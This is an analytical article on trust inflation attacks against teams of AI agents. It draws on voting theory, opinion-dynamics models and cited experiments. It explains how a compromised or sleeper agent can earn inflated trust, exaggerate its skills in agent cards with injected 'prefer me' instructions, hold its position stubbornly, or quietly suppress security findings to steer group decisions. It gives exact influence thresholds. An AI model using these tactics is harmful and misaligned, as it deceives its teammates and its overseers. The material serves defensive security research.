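# Trust inflation attacks on multi-agent systems: how a compromised specialist gains too much influence, and what limits it

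## How agent teams come to rely on a specialist, and what an attacker gains from it

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages and produce a joint result. Most are large language models with tools, so one may search the web while another runs code or reads a company's files. Developers divide the work because they expect a model with a narrow job to do it better than a single model that does everything. But once one agent answers all the questions about security, for example, the other agents have to rely on its answers to some degree, and they may rely on them too much. In a trust inflation attack, the attacker controls an agent that has more influence than its reliability warrants and uses it to steer the whole team.

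### How a team of agents reaches a decision

Each agent's instructions define its role. A specialist has a narrow role, and the other agents rely on it for one kind of question. An orchestrator, either another agent or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and combines the outputs.

A team of five agents might approve or reject changes to a company's software. Four check whether the code works, runs fast enough, matches its documentation and follows company rules. The fifth, the security specialist, looks for flaws that an intruder could exploit. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a larger team of this kind on its own code. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a single model with a general prompt had made vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist. The company's engineers therefore built a system with up to seven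 specialised reviewers, including one for security, and a coordinator above them. The system completed 131,246 review runs in 30 days.

The simplest way to combine the five agents' outputs into one decision is a vote, in which each agent returns "approve" or "reject" and a program counts the results. Equal votes can waste a specialist's expertise, because a security specialist that alone spots a flaw loses four to one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *DynaTrust* to existing defences, most of which treat all agents as equally reliable. Their scheme sets each voter's weight, or share of influence on the result, by multiplying its trust score by the confidence it reports.

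Agents can also discuss a question, with each one giving an answer, reading the others' answers and revising its own until they agree or reach the round limit. In the experiments of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), each message can include the sender's trust weight. An agent might read that Agent 2 has a trust weight of 0.650 and believes the answer is C. An agent has an advantage in these discussions if it keeps its answer while the others revise theirs. A stubborn adversary with high influence and a central place in the network can pull the group to a wrong answer.

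In the remaining arrangement, a coordinator reads everything and decides. Cloudflare's coordinator merges duplicate findings, drops those it judges speculative or false, and can read the source code when unsure. It then applies a fixed rubric, under which one critical finding blocks the change but a single warning on an otherwise clean change does not.

### Where trust enters

Trust matters before any agent looks at the code, because the orchestrator must choose which agents get the task. At Cloudflare, a program chooses based on the size of the change and the names of the files. Any change that touches a file with a security-related name goes to the full set of specialists. A change of ten lines or fewer, in files without such names, goes to the coordinator and one general reviewer, and 24,529 reviews in the 30 days used this smaller group. Cloudflare is therefore trusting its sorting rule.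 In a system that instead sends each task to the agent with the best score, an overrated agent also receives more of the work.

Trust then affects whose answer counts more. Sometimes it is an explicit number in a formula. In a team with a coordinator, there may be no number, and the security specialist's weight is how readily the coordinator accepts its reports. The next section covers the arithmetic.

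The least visible effect is that a specialist's omissions can go unchecked. Cloudflare's coordinator receives the reviewers' findings but not information about which tools they use. Its filter can catch a false alarm because there is a finding to examine. If the security reviewer leaves out a flaw, the filter has nothing to examine unless another reviewer reports it. The security reviewer produced 11,985 findings in a month with 78,611 full reviews, so it reported nothing in at least 84 percent of them, and one more empty report would not stand out. Only 484 of its findings were critical, and a compromised reviewer could let a serious flaw through by suppressing just one such finding. Cloudflare does not regard the system as a replacement for human review, so a person may still notice the flaw.

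Often nobody has decided how much the other agents should trust a specialist. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that current orchestrations tend to assume a baseline of trust between agents without modelling how strong it is, what it authorises or how to revoke it.

### Apparent trust and actual reliability

An agent's actual reliability is the probability that it is right on the decision at hand, which can differ from its overall average. A security specialist, for example, may be right 95 percent of the time about web forms but 60 percent of the time about cryptography. Apparent trust is the reliability that the rest of the system credits to the agent. That trust is well calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability, and an agent is itself well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Trust inflation is any process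 that raises apparent trust above actual reliability. If the team treats the specialist as right 95 percent of the time and it is right 80 percent of the time, trust is inflated by 15 percentage points.

Apparent trust takes several forms, some of which have little to do with evidence. It can be a score, as in the system by Li and colleagues, where every agent starts at 1.0, the top of the scale, before it has done anything. It can also be a label. *Belief in Authority* (2026) examined discussions between agents in ChatEval, a framework in which several models evaluate a text together, and found that agents with authoritative roles had extra influence even when the experiment controlled for the content of the conversation. Roles based on expertise carried more influence than roles based on formal office, so a security "expert" may gain influence over its team from its label. The effect arose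 because the authoritative agents held their positions while the general agents gave way.

What looks like trust can also be just a habit of deferring, which is harder to measure. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) measures trust separately through a questionnaire, investment games and receptiveness to persuasion. It warns that models may be unable to judge how vulnerable they are to agents that abuse their trust. Asking the coordinator how much it trusts the security specialist may therefore be a poor way to measure that trust.

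An overrated agent need not be hostile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams that hire agents from outside providers. They distinguished malicious agents from "free riding", in which the provider charges for a strong model but runs a cheaper one, so the team overrates the agent. To measure the damage, they replaced GPT-4o with weaker Llama models in one role at a time. On a code-writing task, three of the frameworks they tested lost 20, 78 and 79 percent of their performance when the weak model held the central role, and lost nothing when it held another role. In the framework that lost 79 percent, a moderator oversees a debate, and weak debaters improved the results.

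Zhang and colleagues also instructed agents to slip subtle errors into their answers. When they targeted the debate's moderator, performance on the coding task fell by 79.36 percent, almost exactly as much as with an incompetent moderator. In AgentVerse, deliberate errors reduced performance by 90.52 percent, compared with only 20 percent when a weak model filled the coding role.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a careful attacker, because a compromised agent chooses when to err, while an honest but overrated one errs where its abilities run out. Suppose the security specialist reviews 1,000 changes, five of which contain a flaw that the attacker wants in the product. An honest specialist that is right 95 percent of the time makes 50 mistakes, and if these fall at random, each of the five flaws has a one-in-twenty chance of getting past it. A compromised specialist that is wrong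 only on those five has a better record, 99.5 percent, but approves every flaw the attacker wants.

### What the attacker controls

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can do, gives the attacker control of one agent's messages and nothing else. The attacker cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions, forge messages in their names or change the aggregation rule, which is the procedure that turns the agents' outputs into a decision. It can use its messages to persuade the other agents, and to behave well for a time so that its trust score rises. It needs their trust because it cannot change the decision directly, for example by editing the vote count.

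An attacker can realistically gain control of one agent. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a set of small demonstrations. In the basic case, an orchestrator sends a web-browsing agent to a malicious page, and the text on that page leads the browsing agent to hand harmful code to a second agent. The second agent runs the code because it accepts a teammate's message unchecked, even though the attacker never had access to it. Other demonstrations use a malicious tool, or a false "user preference" that the browsing agent stores in its memory and follows on later visits. An outside provider can also supply an agent that the attacker controlled from the start. Li and colleagues concentrate on the sleeper agent, which behaves normally, accumulates trust and turns malicious only when a particular kind of query appears.

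In the software team, the attacker may want a good change rejected or a bad one approved. Under a rubric like Cloudflare's, a false critical finding can block a good change, but people notice when a change is blocked. The coordinator can check the claim, the developer can dispute it, and a human reviewer can force approval by writing "break glass", which happened 288 times in the 30 days. Approving a bad change prompts none of these responses, and the attacker only needs the agent responsible for finding the problem to report nothing.

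Researchers usually report such outcomes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong result the attacker wants, but studies define success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system executed malicious code or behaved dangerously. By that standard, agents that put harmful code into their responses succeeded every time against two frameworks, Reflexion and AutoGen, and about 41 percent of the time against a third, CrewAI. These figures measure how often a team runs what a member gives it. They do not isolate the effect of inflated trust, and comparing them with a success rate for wrong votes would mean little.

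### Other names for the problem

"Trust inflation attack" is not a settled term. The nearest entry in a standard catalogue of attack techniques is MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation*. It covers attackers who build a credible record for a model or software package, through real downloads and harmless early versions, so that developers adopt it and later receive a malicious update. The pattern is the same, but here people choose which component to trust, and attackers inflate its reputation before any team of agents starts work.

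Some of these attacks have older names in research on trust between networked devices and programs. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes the self-promoting attack, in which an agent recommends itself, is selected as a service provider and then acts maliciously. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that self-promotion works especially well on agents that have never dealt with the attacker. In an on-off attack, the agent alternates good and bad behaviour so that its score never falls far enough to matter. Decay, which gives older evidence less weight, affects this tactic because it discounts past misconduct as well as past merit. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues) discusses "camouflage attacks" by dishonest advisers, which closely resemble the sleeper agent. Ballot-stuffing,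 where a group of agents praises a bad one, needs several accomplices, so it falls outside a threat model with one compromised agent.

A compromised agent could also gain influence through the confidence scores it reports. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that combines several agents' scores into one. In its hypothetical example, a compromised fraud-detection agent reports 95 percent, a policy agent reports 60 percent, and the person who approves a refund sees 85 percent. Nguyen and colleagues generated their list of threats with the help of an AI model and had an expert review it, so the attack's inclusion does not show that anyone has carried it out.

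Research on authority bias studies the agents that defer. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had agents of unequal status try to persuade each other, and GPT-5 judged whether they succeeded. The higher-status agent succeeded more often in every model, and its advantage was larger in small models such as Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-5. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "authority deference bias" as a designated authority swaying a decision more than its evidence would justify. This definition also covers cases without an attacker, since the authority may be biased, out of date or mistaken.

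## How an overrated agent can control a joint decision

Suppose the five reviewers in the software team vote on whether a change is safe. Four generalists are each right 70 percent of the time, and the team believes the security specialist is right 97 percent of the time. Decision theory specifies exactly how much more the specialist's vote should count, and at 97 percent it outweighs the other four combined.

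### The best weights for independent voters

Nitzan and Paroush studied how to combine voters of unequal ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the resulting rule for a group that chooses between two options. A voter that is right with probability p gets this weight:

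weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the voter is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. A voter that guesses has odds of 1 and a weight of zero. The weight is 0.847 for a voter that is right 70 percent of the time, 2.197 at 90 percent and 4.595 at 99 percent. The weight has no upper limit. A program adds up the weights behind each option and picks the one with the larger total.

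The rule uses logarithms because evidence from independent voters multiplies. A vote from an agent that is right 70 percent of the time makes its answer 2.33 times as likely as the alternative. Two such votes that agree make it 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44, times as likely. Adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the option with the larger total is the more probable.

The rule is optimal only if the voters make their mistakes independently, the two options start out equally likely, and the program uses each voter's true p. If one option is more likely from the start, Shapley and Grofman keep the same weights but require a larger majority for the other option.

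Under these conditions, a weighted vote can beat both a simple majority and the best single member. Shapley and Grofman give an example with five voters whose reliabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90 percent of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the two strong voters decide when they agree and the three weaker ones break the tie when they disagree.

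In another of their examples, the voters have reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third voter alone. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls this the "expert rule" and treats it as one case of a general optimal procedure. If the first voter's reliability rises from 0.55 to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. The strongest voter then goes from deciding every outcome to having one vote in three, even though its own weight hasn't changed, because a voter's power also depends on the weights of the other members.

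### The five-agent vote

In the software team, the four generalists each have a weight of 0.847, for a total of 3.39. A specialist credited with a reliability of 0.97 has a weight of 3.48, so it wins even when all four generalists disagree. It can outvote them whenever its credited reliability is above about 0.967.

If the specialist really is right 97 percent of the time, the team should accept this outcome, because it raises the team's accuracy to 97 percent, from 90.8 percent under equal votes. If the specialist is no better than the others, the team ignores four useful opinions, and its accuracy is 70 percent instead of 83.7 percent. If the specialist is compromised, the team is wrong on every question that the attacker targets. With equal votes it would have been right on 65.2 percent of those questions, because three of the four generalists can outvote the specialist and the fourth.

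The same arithmetic gives the team's accuracy at lower levels of trust:

| Reliability credited to the specialist | Allies the specialist needs to win | Team accuracy if the specialist's actual reliability is 0.97 | Team accuracy if it is 0.7 | Team accuracy on targeted questions if it is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 0.845 | Two | 0.908 | 0.837 | 0.652 |
| Between 0.845 and 0.967 | One | 0.969 | 0.766 | 0.240 |
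| Above 0.967 | None | 0.970 | 0.700 | 0 |

The specialist's influence rises in steps. Raising its score from 0.55 to 0.80 leaves every decision the same as under equal votes. Raising it from 0.96 to 0.97 means the other agents can no longer outvote it. That last increase improves accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point when the high score is correct, but lowers accuracy on the targeted questions by 24 points when the specialist is compromised. An attacker therefore has a specific score to reach, and raising trust further has no effect on this vote.

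### Why the rule fails when the estimate is wrong

The formula requires the voter's actual reliability, but a real team has only an estimate. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that Nitzan and Paroush's result does not address reliabilities estimated from data.

*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that accuracy falls in steps as the trust in one voter moves away from its actual reliability, as in the table above. Small errors often do no harm because they leave every decision unchanged, but a team at the edge of a step can lose accuracy from a tiny error. The paper's numerical examples suggest that overestimating a voter does more damage than underestimating it. The software team fits this pattern. Crediting a 0.97 specialist with only 0.7 lowers the team's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while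 crediting a 0.7 specialist with 0.97 lowers it by about 14.

Bai and colleagues also show that if the estimates are unbiased, meaning too high about as much as too low, the accuracy the team expects equals the accuracy it gets on average. They also put an upper bound on the loss from not knowing the exact reliabilities. For five voters each credited with a reliability of 0.7, whose actual reliabilities stay within 0.05 of that figure, the bound is just under 6 percentage points.

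Neither result protects a team from trust inflation, because the attacker deliberately raises one estimate and the errors no longer cancel. The team with the inflated specialist calculates its expected accuracy as 97 percent, but its true accuracy is 70 percent, or zero on the targeted questions. The team would have no internal sign that anything was wrong, because it calculates its expected accuracy from the inflated score.

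Bai and colleagues ignore the vote of any agent that is wrong more than half the time. The formula gives such an agent a negative weight, so the program could instead count its vote for the opposite option. They advise against this because a malicious agent that knows about the reversal can push the group to a wrong answer by voting correctly.

The formula also requires votes to be independent. Four generalists that run on the same underlying model may share its blind spots, which would make four matching votes weaker evidence than their combined weight implies. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters whose choices go together as a single bloc with one reliability. If the four generalists always gave the same answer, their combined weight would be 0.847 instead of 3.39, and a specialist credited with a reliability above 0.7 would outvote them. Correcting for shared errors in this way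 therefore makes the team easier to control with an inflated score.

Shapley and Grofman also describe a group that resembles a team with one compromised member. One of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which one, and each of the others is right with probability r. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority but rejects a unanimous vote. No weighted vote can do this. For r = 0.9, the rule raises accuracy from 81 percent under simple majority voting to 82 percent. It doesn't help against an attacker that errs only on chosen questions, because a unanimous vote is usually right on the others.

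### How opinions move in a discussion

When agents discuss a question, the specialist can also change the other agents' answers before anyone counts them. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* analyses this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and describes how people's opinions change in a group. Each agent holds a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. After every round, its new belief is a mixture of its initial belief, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours, meaning the agents whose messages it reads:

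new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs

The first parameter, γ (gamma), is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly it holds to the answer it gave before the discussion. The second, α (alpha), is its resistance to changing its current belief. The agent divides the remaining influence among its neighbours, using weights that add up to 1. Apparent trust enters the model through these weights.

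With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, for example, a new belief is 25 percent initial belief, 37.5 percent current belief and 37.5 percent neighbours' beliefs. Once the discussion has settled, the current belief no longer changes, and only the balance between the initial belief and the neighbours matters. In this case the balance is 0.4 to 0.6. The second number is the agent's susceptibility, ψ (psi), and its general formula is:

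ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

Suppose six agents with this susceptibility all read one another's messages. Five are honest and start certain that a change is unsafe. The sixth, a compromised specialist, insists that it is safe and never changes its position. The honest agents give the specialist a weight of 0.2, the same as any other neighbour. Each honest agent's probability that the change is safe rises to 7.5 percent after one round and 12.6 percent after two, and eventually settles at 23.1 percent. The average over all six agents, including the specialist's own 100 percent, is then 36 percent.

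That average is the attacker's share of the outcome. In general, the team's final average belief is a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs, and the attacker's share is the weight on its own.

### The attacker's share in three layouts

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* derives the share for a completely stubborn attacker in different communication layouts. In a fully connected team, everyone reads everyone. In a star, one central agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, and the leaves cannot read each other. With N agents in total, and with w as the weight that an honest agent gives to the attacker, the shares are:

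- Fully connected: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- Attacker at the hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N
- Attacker at a leaf: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

The term 1/N is the attacker's own belief, which counts in the average like anyone else's. The rest is what it adds by moving the others. The paper speaks of a hijacked consensus when the share is above one half. For six agents with a susceptibility of 0.6, the formulas give these values:

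| Attacker's position | Share at weight 0.2 | Share at weight 0.5 | Condition for a share above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected team | 0.36 | 0.52 | Weight above 0.444 |
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 0.67 | Susceptibility above 0.4, at any weight |
| Leaf of a star | 0.26 | 0.37 | Weight above 0.970 |

In the fully connected team, inflated trust raises the attacker's influence from a minority share to control of the joint decision. It doesn't change the influence of an attacker at the hub, because the leaves hear only the hub. An attacker at a leaf can reach the other leaves only through the hub, so it needs nearly all of the hub's attention to control the average.

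The honest agents can still favour "unsafe" when the share is above one half. In the fully connected team at weight 0.5, each honest agent ends with a probability of 43 percent on "safe". A program that averages the beliefs would approve the change, but one that counts each agent's preferred answer would reject it by five votes to one. The honest agents switch at a lower weight if they start less certain. If each starts with a probability of 70 percent on "unsafe", a weight of 0.267 is enough to move them past 50 percent on "safe", which is only slightly more than the 0.2 that every neighbour gets under equal weights.

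The shares also understate the danger when a coordinator makes the decision, as in the Cloudflare system. The security specialist is then a leaf, but only the final belief of the coordinator, the hub, counts. Suppose everyone except the specialist starts certain that the change is unsafe. By the same model, a coordinator with a susceptibility of 0.6 switches to "safe" once it gives the specialist a weight of 0.762. A coordinator with no initial opinion, which only combines what it hears, switches at a weight of 0.5 if the other reviewers report once and stop. If those reviewers also read the coordinator's view and revise their own, the threshold drops to 0.286, because they move towards the specialist's answer and then report their revised views to the coordinator.

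### Why more honest agents may not help

Adding honest agents dilutes the influence of an attacker that gets the same attention as everyone else. In a fully connected team with a susceptibility of 0.6, the attacker's share of influence falls from 0.36 with six agents to 0.025 with a hundred. But if each honest agent gives half of its attention to the attacker, the share falls only from 0.52 to 0.43, and adding more agents never brings it below that level.

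A trusted specialist is likely to be in the second situation. Adding ten generalist reviewers to the software team does not add another security expert, so all of them may rely on the same one for security questions. The weight that the attacker needs for a takeover rises with the number of agents, but it approaches a limit of (1 − ψ)/ψ, which is 0.667 for a susceptibility ψ of 0.6 and 0.25 for a susceptibility of 0.8. When the attacker is the hub, extra agents help very little even under equal attention, and the attacker's share approaches ψ.

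Another model suggests that a larger team can even be worse off. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a central adviser that learns from many people and advises them in turn. Each person treats the advice as independent evidence although it partly repeats what that person told the adviser, so the group counts the same evidence several times. If the adviser trusts each person to a degree λ₁ and each person trusts the adviser to a degree λ₂, a group of N locks into a false belief once (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. If trust is equal in both directions, the threshold is a trust level of about 0.45 in a group of six but only 0.1 in a group of 101. The study concerns people who use a language model, and it includes no attacker. A coordinator that summarises its agents' views and sends the summary back could create the same loop if the agents treated it as new evidence.

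### Influence without reputation

In the worked examples, the honest agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs. Without that attachment (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its belief can eventually lead every agent connected to it to adopt that belief, even if that agent has a poor reputation. This happens because each round moves the others a little closer to the only belief that stays fixed, and they have no pull back toward their own initial beliefs.

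The weight still affects how long this takes. Suppose five such agents have a resistance of 0.5 and give a stubborn attacker a weight of 0.2. Their distance from the attacker's answer shrinks by 10 percent per round, and the honest agents pass the halfway mark in round seven. With a weight of 0.05, they pass it in round 28. Ending the discussion after ten rounds would stop the second attacker but not the first. Inflated trust therefore helps an attacker in a short discussion, even where persistence alone would eventually win.

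An agent's influence therefore depends on its position and persistence as well as on how much the others trust it, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. An attacker at a hub needs no special trust, while one at a leaf needs a great deal. A very persistent attacker can succeed with little trust and a poor position if the other agents give way easily. Better trust scores can therefore only help so much, since a team with perfectly calibrated weights could still follow a stubborn agent.

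More stubborn honest agents would be less susceptible to influence, but *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* warns that they would also find it harder to reach agreement. A stubborn honest agent with a wrong answer also pulls the result toward that answer.

### What the experiments found

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested these predictions on teams of language models. The experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. The teams answered 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, in which an agent must choose the right software tool for a request.

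Each agent first answered alone and then took part in ten rounds of discussion, reporting its probabilities for the possible answers each time. The experimenters assigned the attacker a random wrong answer as its belief and told it to keep defending that answer and rebutting the others. They fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen formula to the reported probabilities afterwards, and the agents did not use it themselves.

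Their attack success rate counts only damage that the attacker caused. They kept only the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the end of a discussion without an attacker. The rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer to those questions and ended with a wrong one.

In teams of six, the attack success rate was 0.65 for an attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a fully connected team and 0.24 for an attacker at a leaf. These rates are averages over all models, both sets of questions and several personality prompts for the honest agents. The theory predicts this order, which held across the models. The sizes of the rates can't be compared with the shares in the table above, because a share measures average belief, including the attacker's own, while attack success counts honest agents whose answer changed. The 0.65 is close to the calculated 0.67 for a hub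 only by coincidence, since the susceptibility of 0.6 is just an illustration.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the layout. Without any defence, attack success averaged over the three layouts ranged from 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B, with one fixed combination of personality prompts. Prompts that made the honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive generally reduced attack success, but they did little for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model in the test, which had trouble keeping to its assigned personality. Increasing the team from four to eight agents also generally reduced attack success, though it helped least when the attacker was at the hub, as the formulas predict.

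The attacker in these layout experiments had no trust score to inflate, so the experiments concern position and persistence. In a separate test, the researchers attached trust weights to the messages as a defence. An attacker that first earned a high weight by answering correctly did far more damage than one in a team without weights. The section on measured reliability covers this defence.

### How well the model fits

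The fitted model explained most of the movement in the agents' beliefs. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 depending on the language model and the questions. The fits were closest for Gemini 3 Flash and loosest for Ministral-3-14B.

A model with several adjustable parameters can fit past data without being able to predict new data, so the researchers also fitted the model to data through round seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten. R² for these predictions was between 0.766 and 0.968. This is a fairly easy test, since the discussions usually settled within ten rounds and beliefs may have changed little in the last few. Predicting which agent will win a discussion from the team's design alone would be much harder, and the reported fits do not show that the model can do it.

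*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) finds that language models can have biases that do not depend on their initial opinions, and the basic model needs an extra term to capture them. It also notes that fitted weights reflect both the agents' own behaviour and the structure of the particular network. A weight measured in a star network may therefore be inaccurate for the same agents in a fully connected team.

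The formula also assumes that each agent takes in its neighbours' beliefs accurately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all four models it measured distorted these beliefs systematically, in patterns that differed between models. Groups of agents that were not anchored to their initial beliefs compounded the distortion into a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored agents drifted much less. Easily persuaded agents can therefore converge on a wrong belief without an attack.

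The most serious complication is that an agent's influence changes from question to question. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, a follow-up to *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* with two of the same authors, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among five agents without an attacker. The Friedkin–Johnsen model again fitted well, but the best parameters varied widely between questions. Influence was concentrated on a few agents, and the most stubborn ones tended to lead. The agents also consistently reached consensus, which the model predicts only under certain conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. Those are close to the conditions under which one immovable agent completely controls the decision, so the limited shares of influence in the worked examples may be too optimistic for such teams.

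Concentrated influence can help a team. Bause and colleagues show mathematically that a team can beat both its best member and a fixed average if influence goes to whichever agent is competent on the question at hand. In their experiments, competent agents tended to have more influence. But the agents could not observe competence directly, and the strongest predictor of who led was confidence, especially relative to the other agents. Confident agents also held to their answers more, whether or not the majority agreed. Bause and colleagues warn that if this confidence is misplaced, the team may do worse than it would by averaging everyone's initial beliefs.

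## How an agent can appear more reliable than it is

The security specialist needs a credited reliability of about 0.97 to win the five-agent vote on its own, but it can get that score without being right 97 percent of the time. An agent can exaggerate its skills, carry an expert's title, argue with great confidence, collect praise from other agents or build its record on easy tasks. The evidence for these methods comes from demonstrations, simulations and experiments, and none of it documents an attacker using them against a team of agents in real use.

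### What an agent claims about itself

An orchestrator that uses agents from several providers needs information on what each one can do. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file with its name, a description of its skills and the address where it accepts tasks. The orchestrator collects the cards and picks an agent for each request. If a language model makes the choice, it relies on descriptions that the agents' own providers wrote.

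*Agent In the Middle*, from the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, shows how a dishonest card can get an attacker's agent chosen over a better-suited one. The test used four dummy agents on one computer: one repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies and one belonged to the attacker. The attacker's card described its agent as good at everything and included an instruction to prefer it. When asked for the value of one British pound in dollars, the orchestrator chose the attacker's agent. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency agent as the directly relevant one, but picked the attacker's agent for its versatility and supposed priority.

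The attacker's agent then receives the user's data and can return a false answer. LevelBlue gives the example of an exchange rate changed so slightly that nobody notices. An agent that would normally receive one kind of task could receive every kind. In the software team, a reviewer with an exaggerated card might receive every change that touches security, which would give it more chances to let a flaw through before any vote.

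The demonstration shows only one query, and its card combined exaggeration with a direct instruction. Such an instruction is a form of prompt injection, which is text that a model receives as data but obeys as a command. Because the card used both techniques, the result does not show whether exaggeration alone would have been enough. This matters for defence because a filter might catch an instruction hidden in a description, but a false claim of skill looks just like a true one.

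Digital signatures don't solve this problem. A provider signs a card with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from publishing a card in another provider's name, but a provider can still sign an exaggerated description. The signature also stays valid if an attacker later takes over an agent whose owner signed a truthful card. Somebody has to test an agent on currency conversions to find out whether it does them correctly.

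### Expert labels and rank

A team's own designers can inflate trust through the way they describe one agent to the others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* tested this with five agents that handled a medical case one after another:

- A data agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
- A guideline agent applied current medical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment plan.
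- A senior clinician, which the researchers had prompted to have strong biases, dismissed the written data and recommended a wrong plan that seemed safe.
- An auditor checked for allergies, dosing errors and absolute contraindications, meaning conditions that rule a treatment out for a patient.
- A summariser wrote the final plan.

The researchers changed only what the auditor and the summariser were told about the clinician. The instructions either did not mention the clinician's standing or described it as highly experienced while noting that authorities can be wrong. Neither version told the two agents to follow the clinician.

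The final plan was correct in all ten runs without the cue and wrong in all ten with it. The clinician gave the same bad advice in both conditions, and the correct plan was always available from the guideline agent. With the cue, the summariser and the auditor both switched to the clinician's advice, so the auditor passed on the error it should have caught.

The paper calls this a deterministic failure, but ten runs per condition are too few to establish that. If the runs were independent, the results would be compatible with an error rate as high as 31 percent without the cue and as low as 69 percent with it. Even that difference would be a very large effect. A more serious limitation is that the auditor had little means of resisting, because the researchers restricted it to procedural checks and told it not to add its own clinical reasoning. An auditor allowed to weigh the two plans might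 have objected more often.

Other experiments found weaker and less consistent effects. In *Belief in Authority*, an ordinary agent and an agent with an authoritative role discussed which of two texts was better, over 12 turns. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's agreement with an "expert" rose from 70.0 to 76.3 percent between the first and fourth turns, while its agreement with a "judge" fell from 86.3 to 85.0 percent. Agreement changed little after the fourth turn. The authority also lost its influence when it rated both texts equally, so an authoritative label helps only an agent that takes a clear position.

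Agents in a discussion tend to converge anyway, so for comparison the researchers kept a conversation identical and changed only the second agent's role. With DeepSeek R1, agreement with the second agent rose by 5 percentage points when it was an ordinary member of the public and by 13.8 points when it was an expert. With GPT-4o, the rise was 7.5 points for the ordinary agent and only 5 for the expert, even though agreement with the expert started much lower and had more room to grow. By this measure, the expert label increased the agent's influence only with DeepSeek R1. The texts had no objectively correct ranking, so the study can't show whether deference led to worse decisions.

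*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* shows how much the advantage of higher status varied between models, in pairs such as head chef and sous chef:

| Model | Success of a low-status persuader | Success of a high-status persuader | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
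| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

Status added about 6 points in the three smaller models and between 1.6 and 3.7 points in the larger ones. The smallest differences are somewhat uncertain because human annotators agreed with the AI judge in only 83 percent of cases. Still, a title seems to help an attacker more in a team that runs on small, cheap models.

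A person's stated rank can strongly influence a model that has no other way to judge their endorsement. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions followed by one line stating which answer a person preferred, without reasons, and varied that person's rank. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of a set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year medical student, 9.3 points from a chief resident, and 35.6 points from a board-certified physician. With the physician's wrong endorsement, accuracy fell to 18.7 percent and the model became more confident in its wrong answers. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so the deference that an attacker exploits also helps the model benefit from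 a good expert.

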